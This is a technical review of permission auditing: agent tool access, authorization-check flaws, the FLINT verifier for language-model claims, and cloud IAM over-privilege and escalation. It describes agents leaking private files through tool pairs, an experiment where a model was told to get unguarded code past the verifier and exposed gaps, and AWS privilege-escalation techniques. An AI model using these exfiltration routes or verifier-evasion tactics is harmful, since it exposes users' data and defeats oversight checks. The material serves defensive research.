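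Two of the researchers checked the model by independently reviewing 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had cleared, and a third settled their disagreements. They found eight errors among the flagged tools and five, or 2.5%, among the cleared ones. The recall of 97% comes from this evenly split sample, but the model cleared about eight times as many tools as it flagged. If 2.5% of all 15,123 cleared tools are mismatched, the model missed about 380, and its recall across the whole collection is nearer 83%. That estimate is rough because it rests on only five errors, but the true rate of mismatches is probably somewhat above 11.2%.

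### Testing what a tool can reach

A tool's description can be accurate but omit the tool's limits, such as which folders it may use when it stages local files. Huang, Tang and colleagues therefore compare a tool's access to files with what the tool seems to need. Their system, MCP-FSD, uses a language model to find each tool's code and the parameters that can contain a file path. The model also drafts a list of folders the tool should be able to use, based on the tool's description, its parameters and the settings that start the server.

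The system then runs the tool to test that boundary. It puts a fake password file outside the permitted folders and makes three attempts:

1. It calls the tool with a malicious path and no sandbox. The attack succeeds if the reply contains the fake password.
2. It makes an ordinary call in a sandbox that enforces the boundary. The tool must still work.
3. It repeats the malicious call in the sandbox. The password must not appear.

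This procedure confirmed 150 cases. In 136 of them, the evidence was the exact text of the planted password, so the model had little room to misjudge what happened. It is less certain whether the tool was supposed to have that access. If the model draws the boundary too tightly, it will treat legitimate access as a violation, and the researchers did not measure how often the boundaries were right.

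A less intensive screen covers more servers but provides weaker evidence. A language model sorted 4,806 servers by purpose, and 787 of them (16.4%) could work with files even though the model had not classed them as file servers. Many of these servers have a good reason to work with files, such as saving their own data.

### Permissions that arise from combining tools

Suppose an agent has 15 tools, and an auditor has reviewed each one and found it acceptable. Any of the 15 can come first and any of the other 14 second, which makes 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs that nobody has reviewed. The order matters, as three of those pairs show:

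| First call | Second call | What the pair makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | `send_message` | The agent can send a private file to someone else |
| `send_message` | `read_file` | Nothing new, because the message has gone before the agent reads the file |
| `read_file` | `get_weather` | The agent can put the file's text in the city name, which goes to an outside service |

The tool that reads private files creates a risk of leaks only when the agent can also send their contents out. The weather tool lets it do so through the tool's parameters, though few people would notice this from the description. An auditor therefore has to check where each tool's code sends its parameters.

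The auditor can label each tool by whether it reads private data and whether it sends anything outside, rather than review all 210 pairs by hand. If three tools read private data and three others send something out, only 3 × 3 = 9 pairs can leak data in this way. A sixteenth tool would add 30 ordered pairs but need only one more set of labels. With 15 tools, there are 2,730 chains of three different tools, so reviewing chains one by one quickly becomes impractical.

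These labels miss combinations in which one tool changes something that another relies on. For example, the flawed `git_add` tool copies a private key into Git's records but returns only an acknowledgement. `git_diff_staged` then shows the agent what is staged, including the key.

Another tool on the same server, `git_init`, could turn any folder the user can write to into a repository, including the one that holds the user's private keys. The other Git tools could then display the keys, and a check that files lie inside the repository would have passed. The maintainers removed `git_init` from the server. To catch such cases, an auditor also has to record what each tool changes and which other tools depend on it.

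None of the scanners above searches for these chains systematically. MCP-FSD tests sequences that its researchers specify, and Agent Audit compares tools' names and descriptions across servers. ABSENTIA's method of pairing routes that involve the same file might be adapted to tools, but nobody in these studies has tried it.

Combinations across servers are even harder to foresee. One developer writes a server that reads files, another writes one that sends messages, and the danger arises only when a user installs both. The Tymshare compiler became dangerous in a similar way, when someone gave correct code a new permission. *AGATE* (2026) notes that each operation in such an attack can be legitimate, and that the order, arguments and authorization determine whether the combined operations cross a protected boundary. An assistant that emails reports to clients needs both abilities, so the system's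 owner should decide whether to accept the combination.

### What a list of tools cannot show about use

An inventory shows what an agent can do but not how it uses its tools. Two agents with identical tools can differ in how often they send messages, if at all, who receives them, and whether text from a stranger's web page influenced the messages.

Trustworthy records of past calls can answer some of these questions. Li and colleagues point out that agents write their own audit logs, so an auditor should prefer records that the agent cannot alter. Even those can be incomplete. *AGATE* notes that the program around the model may record a call without detecting what a remote service does as a result.

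Records also can't prove that a tool is unnecessary. If an agent needs a tool only for the annual accounts, a month of logs may show no calls to it. Removing the tool would stop the agent from preparing the accounts, but keeping it leaves a permission that an attacker could use during the eleven months when the agent doesn't need it. The same problem applies to the cloud roles that some tools hold, each of which can grant thousands of permissions.

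## Tracing whether a permission check guards the right thing

Once auditors have a list of routes or tools, they have to trace what guards each one. A guard can run on every request and still check the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues found an example in a popular business-intelligence platform, in the route that deletes a personal access token, which is a credential that a script uses to call the platform on the token owner's behalf.

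Suppose Ana asks to delete token 7, which belongs to Ben. The route checks that Ana is logged in, then passes her account and the token number to another part of the program, called a service. The service fills in a record that describes a token and passes it to a permission library. If the library rejects the request, the service stops. Otherwise it deletes token 7. The flaw is in how the service fills in the record:

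| Field | Value in the record | Source of that value | Value stored for token 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Ana's | Ana's login | Ben's |
| Owner | Ana | Ana's login | Ben |
| Token number | 7 | Ana's request | 7 |

The library therefore checks an imaginary token 7 that belongs to Ana, and allows the deletion. It would let any user delete any token, because the service never reads the stored token before deleting it.

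Yang and colleagues confirmed the flaw on their own copy of the platform, using two accounts with the lowest default role. When the attacker tried to renew the victim's token, the platform returned an error, because that route searches only the caller's own tokens. But the attacker's request to delete the token succeeded, and the token stopped working immediately. On a live system, this would break every automated job that used the token.

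The check looks correct at a glance because it uses the right library, specifies the right action and type of object, and stops the request on failure. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a language model, to find authorization flaws in the code, and it reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the faulty check.

Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) describes a simpler case in Indico, a conference-management application. (IDOR, short for insecure direct object reference, is another name for the invoice flaw.) A function that returns a user's details starts with the caller in the variable `user`, then overwrites it with the user whose details the caller wants. The permission check, `user.can_be_modified(user)`, then tests whether that user may edit their own profile, which is always true. Indico's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.3.8,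 according to *CVE-2025-59034* (2025) in OSV's public vulnerability database.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the Indico flaw, which lies entirely within one function, but it did much worse when the relevant code was spread out. In Semgrep's test, more than half of its 22 findings were right when the check was missing or confined to one function or file, but none of its 37 findings were right when the application spread its checks over several files or applied them automatically. That test used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and newer agents do considerably better.

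### Letting a model propose and a verifier decide

Yang and colleagues built a tool called FLINT that checks a language model's claims that code is protected more strictly than its claims that code needs protection. The model lists the places where an endpoint reads or changes stored data, and FLINT accepts that list without proof because an invented entry can at worst cause a false alarm. The model also lists the guards that supposedly protect each access, but a guard counts only if the verifier, a conventional program that uses no model, confirms it in the code. Only the verifier can clear an access.

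Other research supports checking claims that code is safe more strictly than claims that it is vulnerable. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models audit C and C++ functions using notes in the style of a static analyzer. Some notes were true, and others were false claims that a missing check was present or that a check added by a repair was missing. The false assurances reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and often raised it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

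Telling the models to treat the notes sceptically did not reliably help. Having a model check each note in a separate step and then showing it which notes were wrong worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but the gain for another was smaller and could have been chance. Liu and Gao tested isolated functions, so the effect on authorization checks in a whole application may differ.

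The asymmetry also follows from logic, because one successful request proves a flaw, but dismissing a warning means ruling out every such request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to warnings about memory and integer errors in Android kernel drivers. In its tool, EVIDENT, a model writes a small program that isolates the relevant code, and a static analyzer determines whether the reported error can occur there.

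EVIDENT was tested on 200 warnings, 40 of which were about real bugs. It dismissed 49% to 64% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and none of the real bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the decision itself, it dismissed between 11 and 18 of the 40 real bugs. Its overall accuracy was still 2 to 5.5 points higher than EVIDENT's because it also dismissed more false alarms, so comparing the two on accuracy alone would favour the method that dismisses real bugs.

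Such combinations of a language model and a rule-based program are usually called *neuro-symbolic*. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026) applies the same principle to proving programs correct. A model may propose a property of a loop, but a checker must prove it before the system uses it.

### What the model has to write down

FLINT examines one endpoint at a time. It first collects the endpoint's handler, the guards declared on it, and the functions it calls, down to two levels. From this code, the model writes an authorization certificate, a structured list with three parts:

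- the expression that identifies the caller
- every stored object that the request selects, with each access to it
- every statement that restricts which objects this caller may reach

For each access and each guard, the prompt requires the model to copy the relevant line of code exactly and give its location. The model must also classify each guard, for example as a comparison with the object's owner, a query restricted to the caller's records, or a call to a permission function. The prompt instructs the model not to say whether the endpoint is vulnerable.

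For the token route, the model identifies `req.account` as the caller, the token as the object and the deletion as the access. It cites no guard at first and requests the service's code. The verifier also adds code it finds missing, then flags that nothing in the certificate restricts which token the caller may delete. The model responds by citing the call to the permission library. FLINT treats this defence like any other claim, so the verifier must then test it.

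### Tracing where each value comes from

The verifier first traces where each value in the check comes from, which Yang and colleagues call origin tracing. A value can come from the caller's authenticated identity, the request, a stored record, or a constant in the code. Injection scanners only have to detect whether input from the request can reach a dangerous operation. Verifying an authorization check requires finer distinctions, because the check has to relate the right user to the right object.

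The most important distinction is between the caller's identity and the contents of the request. Ana controls everything in her request, including any user number, but she cannot change her identity, which comes from the login. If a route compares an invoice's owner with a user number from the request, she can pass the check for Ben's invoices by sending his number.

To find a value's origin, the verifier traces each variable back to where the program set it. If the variable is a function parameter, the verifier checks what each caller passes in. In the token service, the record's owner and organisation come from `req.account` and the token number comes from the address in Ana's request, so none of these values comes from the stored token.

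The verifier then tests the four conditions that a check must meet. Using FLINT, Yang and colleagues found 112 flaws in real applications, and the last column shows how many of these failed each condition:

| Condition | What the verifier looks for | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The check is about the authenticated caller | It uses the caller's identity from the login, not one named in the request | 12 |
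| It concerns the object being accessed | It uses the stored object or the identifier that selects it | 41 |
| Failure stops the request | The failing branch returns or raises an error, or the query leaves out other users' records | 9 |
| It is strong enough | It grants at least the level of access that the operation needs | 5 |

Another 40 had no check. In four, the check did not cover every identifier in the request, and in one, the request could set a record's owner.

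The token check would pass FLINT's ordinary test of whether a check concerns the right object, because it includes the token's number. FLINT accepts an identifier as sufficient because many permission functions use it to look up the object themselves. An extra rule catches the token flaw by rejecting any permission call whose record contains the caller's identity but nothing from a stored object. In the researchers' tests, this rule added one detection, the token flaw. Without it, FLINT would have accepted the model's defence and cleared the deletion.

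### Levels of access, and every path to it

FLINT rates the caller's authority over each object as none (0), read (1), write (2) or full (3). Reading an object requires level 1, and creating, changing or deleting one requires level 2. A valid comparison with the object's owner grants level 3. For a permission function, FLINT uses the level given in the certificate, but lowers it to level 1 if the function's name or fixed arguments mention only viewing or reading.

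Checking that a user has a role does not show that the user may act on a particular object. One commerce platform let staff with permission to manage customers change a customer's details. The code checked that permission but looked for the account among all users, including administrators. A staff member could therefore change an administrator's email address, reset the password and take over the account. The model had classified this access as needing no further check, but FLINT kept it in the report because the permission was not tied to a particular account.

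A check must also hold on every path that leads to the access. Where two branches of the program meet, FLINT keeps the lower level. Suppose a route deletes a document if the caller owns it or if the request contains `force=true`. The ownership branch has level 3 and the other has level 0, so the result is 0. Anyone can bypass the ownership check by adding `force=true`. If the second condition were instead that the caller is an administrator, FLINT would keep the level at 3, because ordinary users cannot make themselves administrators.

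A permission check must run before the action it guards takes effect. A deletion takes effect when the program carries it out, so a check that follows it is too late. A read takes effect when the data leaves the endpoint, so a route may fetch an invoice and compare its owner with the caller before returning it.

Yang and colleagues measured how much this analysis contributes by having FLINT accept valid checks wherever they appeared. FLINT then flagged 49 of the 69 endpoints with known flaws, down from 61. The 12 it no longer flagged had a valid check in the wrong place, such as after the access or on another branch.

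### The verdict on the token deletion

The verifier can now follow Ana's authority over token 7 from the start of the request:

1. The login check establishes that the caller is Ana. It does not concern any token, so her level is 0.
2. If the permission library rejects the request, the program stops, and that path never reaches the deletion.
3. If the library approves, the program continues. A valid check would raise Ana's level here, but the verifier has rejected this one, so her level stays at 0.
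4. The deletion needs level 2. Since 0 is less than 2, FLINT reports a definite finding.

If the service had first looked for token 7 among Ana's own tokens, as the token-renewal route does, her level would have been 3 and FLINT would have cleared the deletion. The same query would have returned nothing for Ben's token, so the attack would have failed.

Some claims cannot be settled from the available code, for instance when a permission function is in an outside library and its name doesn't indicate what it does. FLINT therefore calculates the level twice. The pessimistic calculation counts only confirmed guards, and the optimistic one also counts unconfirmed guards from the original certificate. FLINT clears an access if the pessimistic level is high enough and reports a definite finding if even the optimistic level is too low. Anything in between becomes a lead for a person to investigate.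 A guard that the model first offers in reply to an objection counts only if the verifier confirms it.

### What a clearance guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about what it means for FLINT to clear an access. On every path to that access, the program must first run a check that stops the request or filters the query, concerns the caller and the selected object, and grants enough authority. The verifier establishes this from the code, whatever the model wrote. The proof rests on five assumptions:

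1. When FLINT follows a call to a function, the program really calls that function.
2. The expression named as the caller really identifies the authenticated user.
3. An accepted permission function really decides whether the caller may access the object, at the level FLINT assigns to it.
4. A restricted query, or a link between an object and its parent, really grants the level given in the certificate.
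5. Guards declared on a route run before its handler.

The third and fourth need the application's policy. For example, the verifier can confirm that a query finds only invoices from the caller's own organisation, but the code might not show whether every colleague is allowed to delete them. Likewise, a function called `can_edit` may return true for everyone in the organisation, which is right in some firms and wrong in others.

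The theorem also covers only accesses that the model listed, so if the model overlooks a deletion, the verifier never examines it. FLINT cleared 335 endpoints across five whole applications, and a later check found that 10 of them call outside code that might hide an unlisted access. EVIDENT has a comparable weakness, since its analyzer examines only the program that the model wrote.

### The 112 flaws in real applications

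Yang and colleagues ran FLINT on 57 popular open-source applications that have several kinds of user. They found 112 previously unreported flaws in 44 of them, including Gitea, Grafana and Strapi. They exploited each flaw on a local copy of the application, using two accounts with the lowest privilege that the endpoint accepts. Eighty-two of the flaws let an attacker read data, and the rest let an attacker change, delete or create it.

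These attacks are much stronger evidence than a model's opinion that the code looks wrong, because they prove that the requests succeed. The developers still have to agree that the requests should fail. The researchers reported every flaw to the developers, and Mattermost, which makes a workplace messaging platform, has confirmed the one in its software.

Most of the flawed endpoints did check something, such as a login, a role or a parent object, so an auditor who only verifies that each route has a guard would pass many of them. The total of 112 does not show how many vulnerable endpoints FLINT missed, or how many findings a person would have to read to reach that total. The researchers used flaws with known fixes to measure both.

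### How FLINT compares with coding agents

The main comparison is a paired test on 69 endpoints from 35 repositories. The last column of the table gives the paired score, the share of pairs that each auditor separated. Yang and colleagues average the results by repository because one repository supplies 15 of the pairs. Every auditor in the table, including Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

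| Auditor | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| FLINT's certificate, without verification | 71.0% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| FLINT, definite findings | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |

Writing a certificate hardly helps if an auditor accepts it without checking. With the verifier, FLINT separated far more pairs than the same model did when it audited the same code directly, but both coding agents did better than FLINT.

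The comparison probably also makes FLINT look better than it is. Yang and colleagues assembled the datasets and developed the tool while running it on them, turning each failure into a general rule, so FLINT's score on unfamiliar code could be lower. The agents ran with their default settings and still outperformed it.

The agents had a much easier task than in a full audit, because the researchers told them which endpoint to examine. Without that help, the unstructured agent of Duarte and colleagues found only 3 of 30 flaws in whole repositories. An agent that starts from one endpoint can spend all its effort following that endpoint's calls. It can also open any file in the repository, whereas the model alone saw only the code that FLINT had selected. Because of this extra reading, Claude Code's model time and cost were both four to five times FLINT's.

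The agents were also less likely to flag code that had really been repaired. FLINT keeps an access in its report when it cannot confirm the new guard, even if the guard is sound. Claude Code could infer from context that such a guard was adequate, and it flagged less than half as many repaired versions as FLINT did.

That readiness could be dangerous if it also made the agents accept guards that only look right. To test this, the researchers altered repaired code so that the original attack worked again, for example by requiring a weaker permission or by recording a failed check without stopping the request. Of 31 such altered guards, the model alone flagged 14, FLINT 24, Claude Code 27 and Codex CLI 30. The differences between FLINT and the agents could be due to chance, but the test gives no evidence that the agents accept faulty guards more often than FLINT does. Both agents also found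 the token flaw.

FLINT identified the exact defect more often than Claude Code or Codex CLI. On 41 newly found flaws, it flagged 33 endpoints, 28 of them for the right reason. Claude Code flagged 34, with 21 for the right reason, and Codex CLI flagged 40, with 23. But the researchers scored the tools differently. FLINT had to report a definite finding at the access that the attack used, while an agent had to cite a line within five lines of it. An agent that explained the flaw correctly could therefore lose credit because it cited the start of the handler. The researchers had also found the 41 flaws themselves, which may favour their own tool.

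These results support FLINT more for its low cost and the reasons it provides than for its accuracy. A certificate costs about $0.006, so it would cost about $1.30 to certify 220 endpoints, the median number of routes in Duarte and colleagues' benchmark. A reviewer can also look up the check that cleared each access, whereas a coding agent provides no such proof when it judges a guard sufficient.

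### Reading FLINT's report on a whole application

False alarms matter more in a real application, where most endpoints may be sound, than in a test where half the code is vulnerable. Yang and colleagues ran FLINT on five whole applications with 786 endpoints. It cleared 43% of them and reported a definite finding on 49%, too many for a reviewer to treat as equally urgent.

FLINT therefore sorts its findings by confidence. The top tier contains those where the model, given the verifier's objection, acknowledges the flaw and describes an attack. The researchers read all 24 findings in that tier. Only eight, a third, were real or plausible flaws. Seven had little impact, such as revealing whether a record exists, and nine were false positives, including five cases of intended behaviour.

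The ranking also put some real flaws lower down. FLINT reported all five flaws already known in these applications, but only two were among those 24 findings, so a reviewer who read only the 24 would have missed the other three. Two of those three were among the findings where the verifier had rejected the model's defence of the code.

### False claims and a different model

The theorem would be of little use if the verifier accepted false claims. Yang and colleagues tested this with 2,926 fabricated claims that cited real lines of code but misdescribed what they did. For example, some described an ordinary function call as a permission check. None cleared an access that the researchers knew to be unguarded.

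The researchers also told the model to get every access accepted, and showed it the verifier's objections. In 34 rounds the model wrote 50,903 claims. None of them got a known unguarded access accepted by the final version of FLINT, but in the first round, an earlier version accepted three of the 34 known flaws the model attacked. The researchers wrote new rules to close the gaps and later made further fixes, but three of the 27 rounds after those fixes exposed new gaps. The model found the last gap in a version the researchers had already declared final.

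The zero in the final results was therefore measured on a verifier that had been repaired against these same attacks, and Yang and colleagues accept that more rounds could expose more gaps. A new attack would have to exploit one of the theorem's assumptions or a part of a claim that the verifier accepts without checking.

FLINT's results also depend heavily on which model writes the certificates. With the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it separated 29.6% of the pairs, compared with 62.8% for V4.1-Flash. The larger model listed no access in 22 of 141 certificates, while V4.1-Flash did so in 6. The researchers wrote the prompts while using V4.1-Flash, so the larger model's lower score may reflect a poor fit with the prompts more than weaker ability.

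Even the same model gives different results from run to run. When V4.1-Flash wrote a second set of certificates, FLINT again flagged 61 of the 69 vulnerable versions, but it flagged 34 repaired versions instead of 21. The verifier always gives the same verdict on the same certificate, so the difference came entirely from the certificates.

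## Comparing granted permissions with needed ones in the cloud

An application can check every request correctly and still hold far more access than it needs. An attacker who takes over the application, perhaps through a flaw in one of its libraries, gains all of that access. In a cloud account, the provider's identity and access management (IAM) system controls what each application may do. Administrators write IAM policies, which list the actions an identity may take and the resources it may take them on.

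Suppose a small program turns stored reports into web pages. It is a serverless function, a piece of code that the cloud provider runs only when a request arrives. It reads files from one bucket, which is Amazon's word for a store in its S3 file service. Its developer gives it this policy:

```
Effect:   Allow
Action:   s3:*
Resource: *
```

The asterisks are wildcards. The first stands for every action in S3, and the second for every bucket in the account, so the function can also delete the payroll files. A policy that fits the job would allow only `s3:GetObject`, the action that reads a file, and only on the reports bucket.

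### Granted, required and used

G is the set of permissions that the policy grants, R the set that the code requires, and U the set that appears in the logs. Over-privilege is G − R, the permissions that are granted but not required.

Suppose that the function also lets readers open an earlier version of a report. This takes a separate permission, `s3:GetObjectVersion`, and nobody has used the feature this quarter. Four of the permissions then compare as follows:

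| Permission | In G | In R | In U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a report | yes | yes | yes |
| Read an earlier version of a report | yes | yes | no |
| Delete a report | yes | no | no |
| Read a payroll file | yes | no | no |

The permissions in the last two rows are over-privilege. An auditor who relied on the logs would calculate G − U instead, remove the last three permissions and break the feature. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) notes the same weakness of logs. Logs can also make the need look too large, because they include an intruder's calls.

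Logs are more useful for deciding what to investigate first. In *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments*, Elsharkawy (2026) compared pairs of events with the same policy but different recorded behaviour. A conventional scoring model that received only the policy and its effects rated both events equally. A model that also received the logs and details of the environment ranked the suspicious event higher in 200 of 207 pairs. But the reference ratings came from a fixed formula that already counted unusual logins and timing, so the model may have learned little more than the formula.

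Reading the source code avoids the problem of unused features, but it misses needed permissions when the program reaches the cloud through an outside library that the analysis doesn't recognise. It also counts unneeded permissions when the code contains calls that never run in production, such as those in test files. No tool can work out exactly which calls every possible program will make.

### Measuring the gap in 789 applications

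Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured over-privilege with a tool called PrivLess, which does not use a language model. It estimates R in four steps:

1. It builds a table of the permissions that each call to Amazon Web Services (AWS) needs, using Amazon's documentation and programming libraries. Reading a file needs `s3:GetObject`, for example, but a call that specifies a version needs `s3:GetObjectVersion`.
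2. It finds the application's functions in a configuration file and uses CodeQL to trace the AWS calls that each one makes, including calls through other parts of the code.
3. It looks up those calls in the table, which gives a first estimate of R.
4. It adjusts the estimate to the developer's policy. It drops any permission that the policy does not grant. It also adds back some granted permissions that the analysis may have missed, provided that the function uses the same service, no other function visibly needs the permission, and the permission fits the kind of access observed.

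The last step prevents many false alarms, but it makes the estimate of needed permissions depend partly on the granted ones. PrivLess assumes the developer granted everything the function needs, so it can't find a missing permission. It may also accept an unnecessary permission because the developer granted it.

The researchers collected 3,363 serverless applications from public GitHub repositories but could analyse only 789, which contained 1,293 functions. The others used unsupported providers or languages, had no suitable policy, or failed during the analysis. In 88.6% of the 789 applications, all functions shared one policy.

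PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 applications, or 47.7%. The average application had 683 permissions and needed 2.4, but the median application had 9 and needed 1. Wildcards in the lists of actions caused the large gap between the averages. Only 184 applications used wildcards, but by the paper's figures those applications held about 98% of all permissions granted.

The paper's headline figure, that developers could remove 99.65% of permissions, may be too high. In one of its case studies, a photo application's 18 functions share a policy with 29 permissions, which makes 18 × 29 = 522 grants. PrivLess found seven image-recognition permissions that no code used and left each function with the other 22, for a total of 18 × 22 = 396 grants. That is a reduction of 24%, but Yeboah-Duako and Datta report 95.8% because they compare the 522 grants with 22 distinct permissions. If they calculated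 the headline figure in the same way, it is also too high, although wildcards would still leave a very large gap between granted and needed permissions.

In another respect, the count is too lenient because it covers actions but not the resources they apply to. Permission to read one bucket counts the same as permission to read all of them. About 630 of the 789 applications had a wildcard in their list of resources, and 354 of those allowed the listed actions on any resource.

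To test whether applications still work with fewer permissions, the researchers ran each function in five applications under the old and the new policy. They did this on AWS and on LocalStack, a program that imitates AWS on a local machine. The new policy preserved the behaviour of 29 of the 31 functions on LocalStack and 21 on AWS. Most of the others were functions that the researchers could not deploy. The preserved functions include six in each environment that failed in the same way under both policies, so only 15 functions were shown to work on AWS with the reduced permissions.

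One function broke because it made a call through outside code that PrivLess could not follow. PrivLess also misses some of the calls in the photo application, which never ran because the researchers could not deploy it. Every forbidden call they tried under the new policies failed.

### Asking a solver about every request

Once somebody has stated a limit on what a policy should allow, software can check that limit exactly. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, describe how. AWS refuses a request unless at least one statement in the policy allows it and no statement denies it. A program can therefore turn a policy P into a logical formula:

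allowed(P) = (some Allow statement matches) and not (any Deny statement matches)

The limit is a second policy, B, which in the example allows only reading from the bucket of reports. The program then asks whether any request satisfies this formula:

allowed(P) and not allowed(B)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, answers the question. It would find a request that satisfies the formula for the function's original policy, such as deleting a payroll file, and report that no such request exists for the narrow policy. Unlike any list of test requests, this check covers every request the formula can describe, including requests for buckets that nobody has created yet.

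AWS has used this method for years in an internal service called Zelkova. According to *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026), Zelkova can check a policy against specific requirements and compare what two policies permit. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that such analysis has been applied far less to Microsoft's cloud.

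The exact answer applies only to the policies in the formula. An identity's real access also depends on policies attached to the resource and on organisation-wide limits. A newer tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, checks several of these policy types together. Somebody still has to supply B. An estimate of R from the source code could serve as a first draft, but it would have all the errors described above.

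Language models are a poor substitute for the solver. Vatsa and colleagues gave models policies from a set of 587 and asked whether AWS would allow or deny each of 20 requests per policy. AWS should allow half of the requests, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were right 59% to 68% of the time. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better, but a solver already gives the exact answer.

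### What a model can add

A solver can show that a policy is too broad without giving administrators an easily readable description of what it allows. Vatsa and colleagues therefore use a conventional program to derive an exact pattern for the allowed resources and a language model to simplify it. The program then measures how closely the two patterns agree, and keeps the exact one if agreement falls below a threshold the user chooses. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change.

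Models can also propose a corrected policy. Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025) built a tool for this in *CloudFix*. The administrator supplies a faulty policy and two lists of requests, those that it must allow and those that it must deny. CloudFix then repeats this loop up to five times:

1. A solver checks each request against the policy. If every answer is right, CloudFix stops.
2. For each wrong answer, the solver looks for the cause. A statement may allow something it should not, a statement may deny something it should not, or no statement may allow a request that should succeed.
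3. A language model receives the policy, the requests and this report, and writes a new policy.
4. The solver checks the new policy, and CloudFix keeps it if it gets more requests right than the old one.

*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar check for policies that a model writes from scratch.

The dataset contains 282 faulty policies that AWS users had posted on a help forum. Most are short, with an average of 1.6 statements. The researchers had a program generate the requests from each policy and reverse the expected answer for some of them, to create errors for CloudFix to repair. This table gives the share of policies that ended up with every request right:

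| Requests per policy | Model without the solver's report on causes | CloudFix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2.5% |

The report on causes clearly helps, but the success rate falls sharply as the list grows. This is partly because Hall and colleagues used CodeLlama-7B, a small, old model that a firm can run on its own machines. Three other small models did much worse with 30 requests. These figures don't establish the limit for current models.

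CloudFix verifies a repair only against the listed requests, so a policy that allowed everything except the requests on the deny list would pass. A stronger model would not remove this weakness in the test. Some of the failed repairs lost restrictions, such as a condition that limited access to certain network addresses. The solver detects such a loss only if one of the listed requests depends on the restriction. Checking the repaired policy against a stated limit, as Zelkova can, would also cover unlisted requests.

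Writing the lists of requests also takes work, and Hall and colleagues had GPT-5 write them from users' descriptions of what they wanted. On ten policies, CloudFix's repaired versions handled an average of 86.4% of these requests correctly. But GPT-5 was also given the correct policy, so the experiment does not show that a model can work out the right requests from the description alone.

### Permissions that lead to further permissions

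Counting excess permissions gives them all equal weight, although one can matter more than hundreds of others. For example, a helpdesk program's policy might let it list users and assign roles, which are named sets of permissions. The policy doesn't mention payroll files, but the program could assign itself the account's Finance role, which can read them.

| Step | What the program does | What it can do afterwards |
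|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | List users, assign roles |
| 1 | Assigns itself the Finance role | The same, and read payroll files |
| 2 | Assigns itself the Administrator role | Anything in the account |

In privilege escalation, a program uses the permissions it has to obtain others. A solver that checked only whether the program's own policy allows reading payroll files would correctly report that it does not, but the program could read them one step later. Before comparing the granted permissions G with the needed permissions R, an auditor therefore has to add to G everything the program could obtain by using its permissions.

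*TAC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023, since revised) calculates this extension for AWS. Its detector draws a graph of how permissions pass between users, groups, roles and services. It first copies permissions along every existing connection until nothing changes. It then uses the attacker's permissions to open new connections, and copies again. If the attacker gains the permission that the auditor wants to protect, the detector reports the full sequence of steps that led to it.

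Their main example is modelled on the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. An attacker controlled a server whose role could not read the stored data but had permission to take on a second role that could read it.

To find the possible connections, the researchers reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations by hand. They grouped the relevant ones into 219 templates, which fall into five categories:

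| How the holder gains permissions | Example | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for them directly | Attaches a broader policy to itself | 15 |
| Has another service grant them | Makes a deployment service change a function's role | 149 |
| Inherits them | Adds itself to a group | 6 |
| Runs code that has them | Replaces the code of a more powerful function | 42 |
| Takes over an identity | Creates a new access key for another user | 7 |

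Hu and colleagues compared their detector with four earlier ones, none of which fully covers even one category. Two of the four entirely miss the second category, which is the largest. In a test with 500 synthetic configurations, 31 public ones and two from real companies, the researchers report that their detector finds every escalation that the existing tools missed. A language model wrote the synthetic configurations and the researchers checked them by hand, but the detector uses no language model. It can still miss a path that depends on an operation the researchers misread or that AWS has added since.

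Applications often have such permissions without needing them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found them in 93 of their 789 applications, only 19 of which needed them. (They give the share as 18.8%, but 93 out of 789 is 11.8%.) They sorted permissions by keywords in their names and did not trace complete paths, so some of the 93 applications may not have one.

### How well agents find these paths

There is little evidence on agents that look for escalation paths. The most relevant test comes from Sola Security, which sells a competing product. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) read-only access to a company's live AWS accounts and asked them 28 questions about the accounts. Sola's product answered the same questions from an inventory it had built beforehand.

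A language model pooled the factual claims from all three answers, weighted them by importance and calculated each system's share, with less credit for claims that named the wrong object. The table gives the scores for four of the questions about permissions:

| Question | Sola's product | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the attack paths to privileged roles? | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
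| Which identities give the widest reach if compromised? | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Which roles can read the S3 buckets? | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| What can the riskiest role reach? | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

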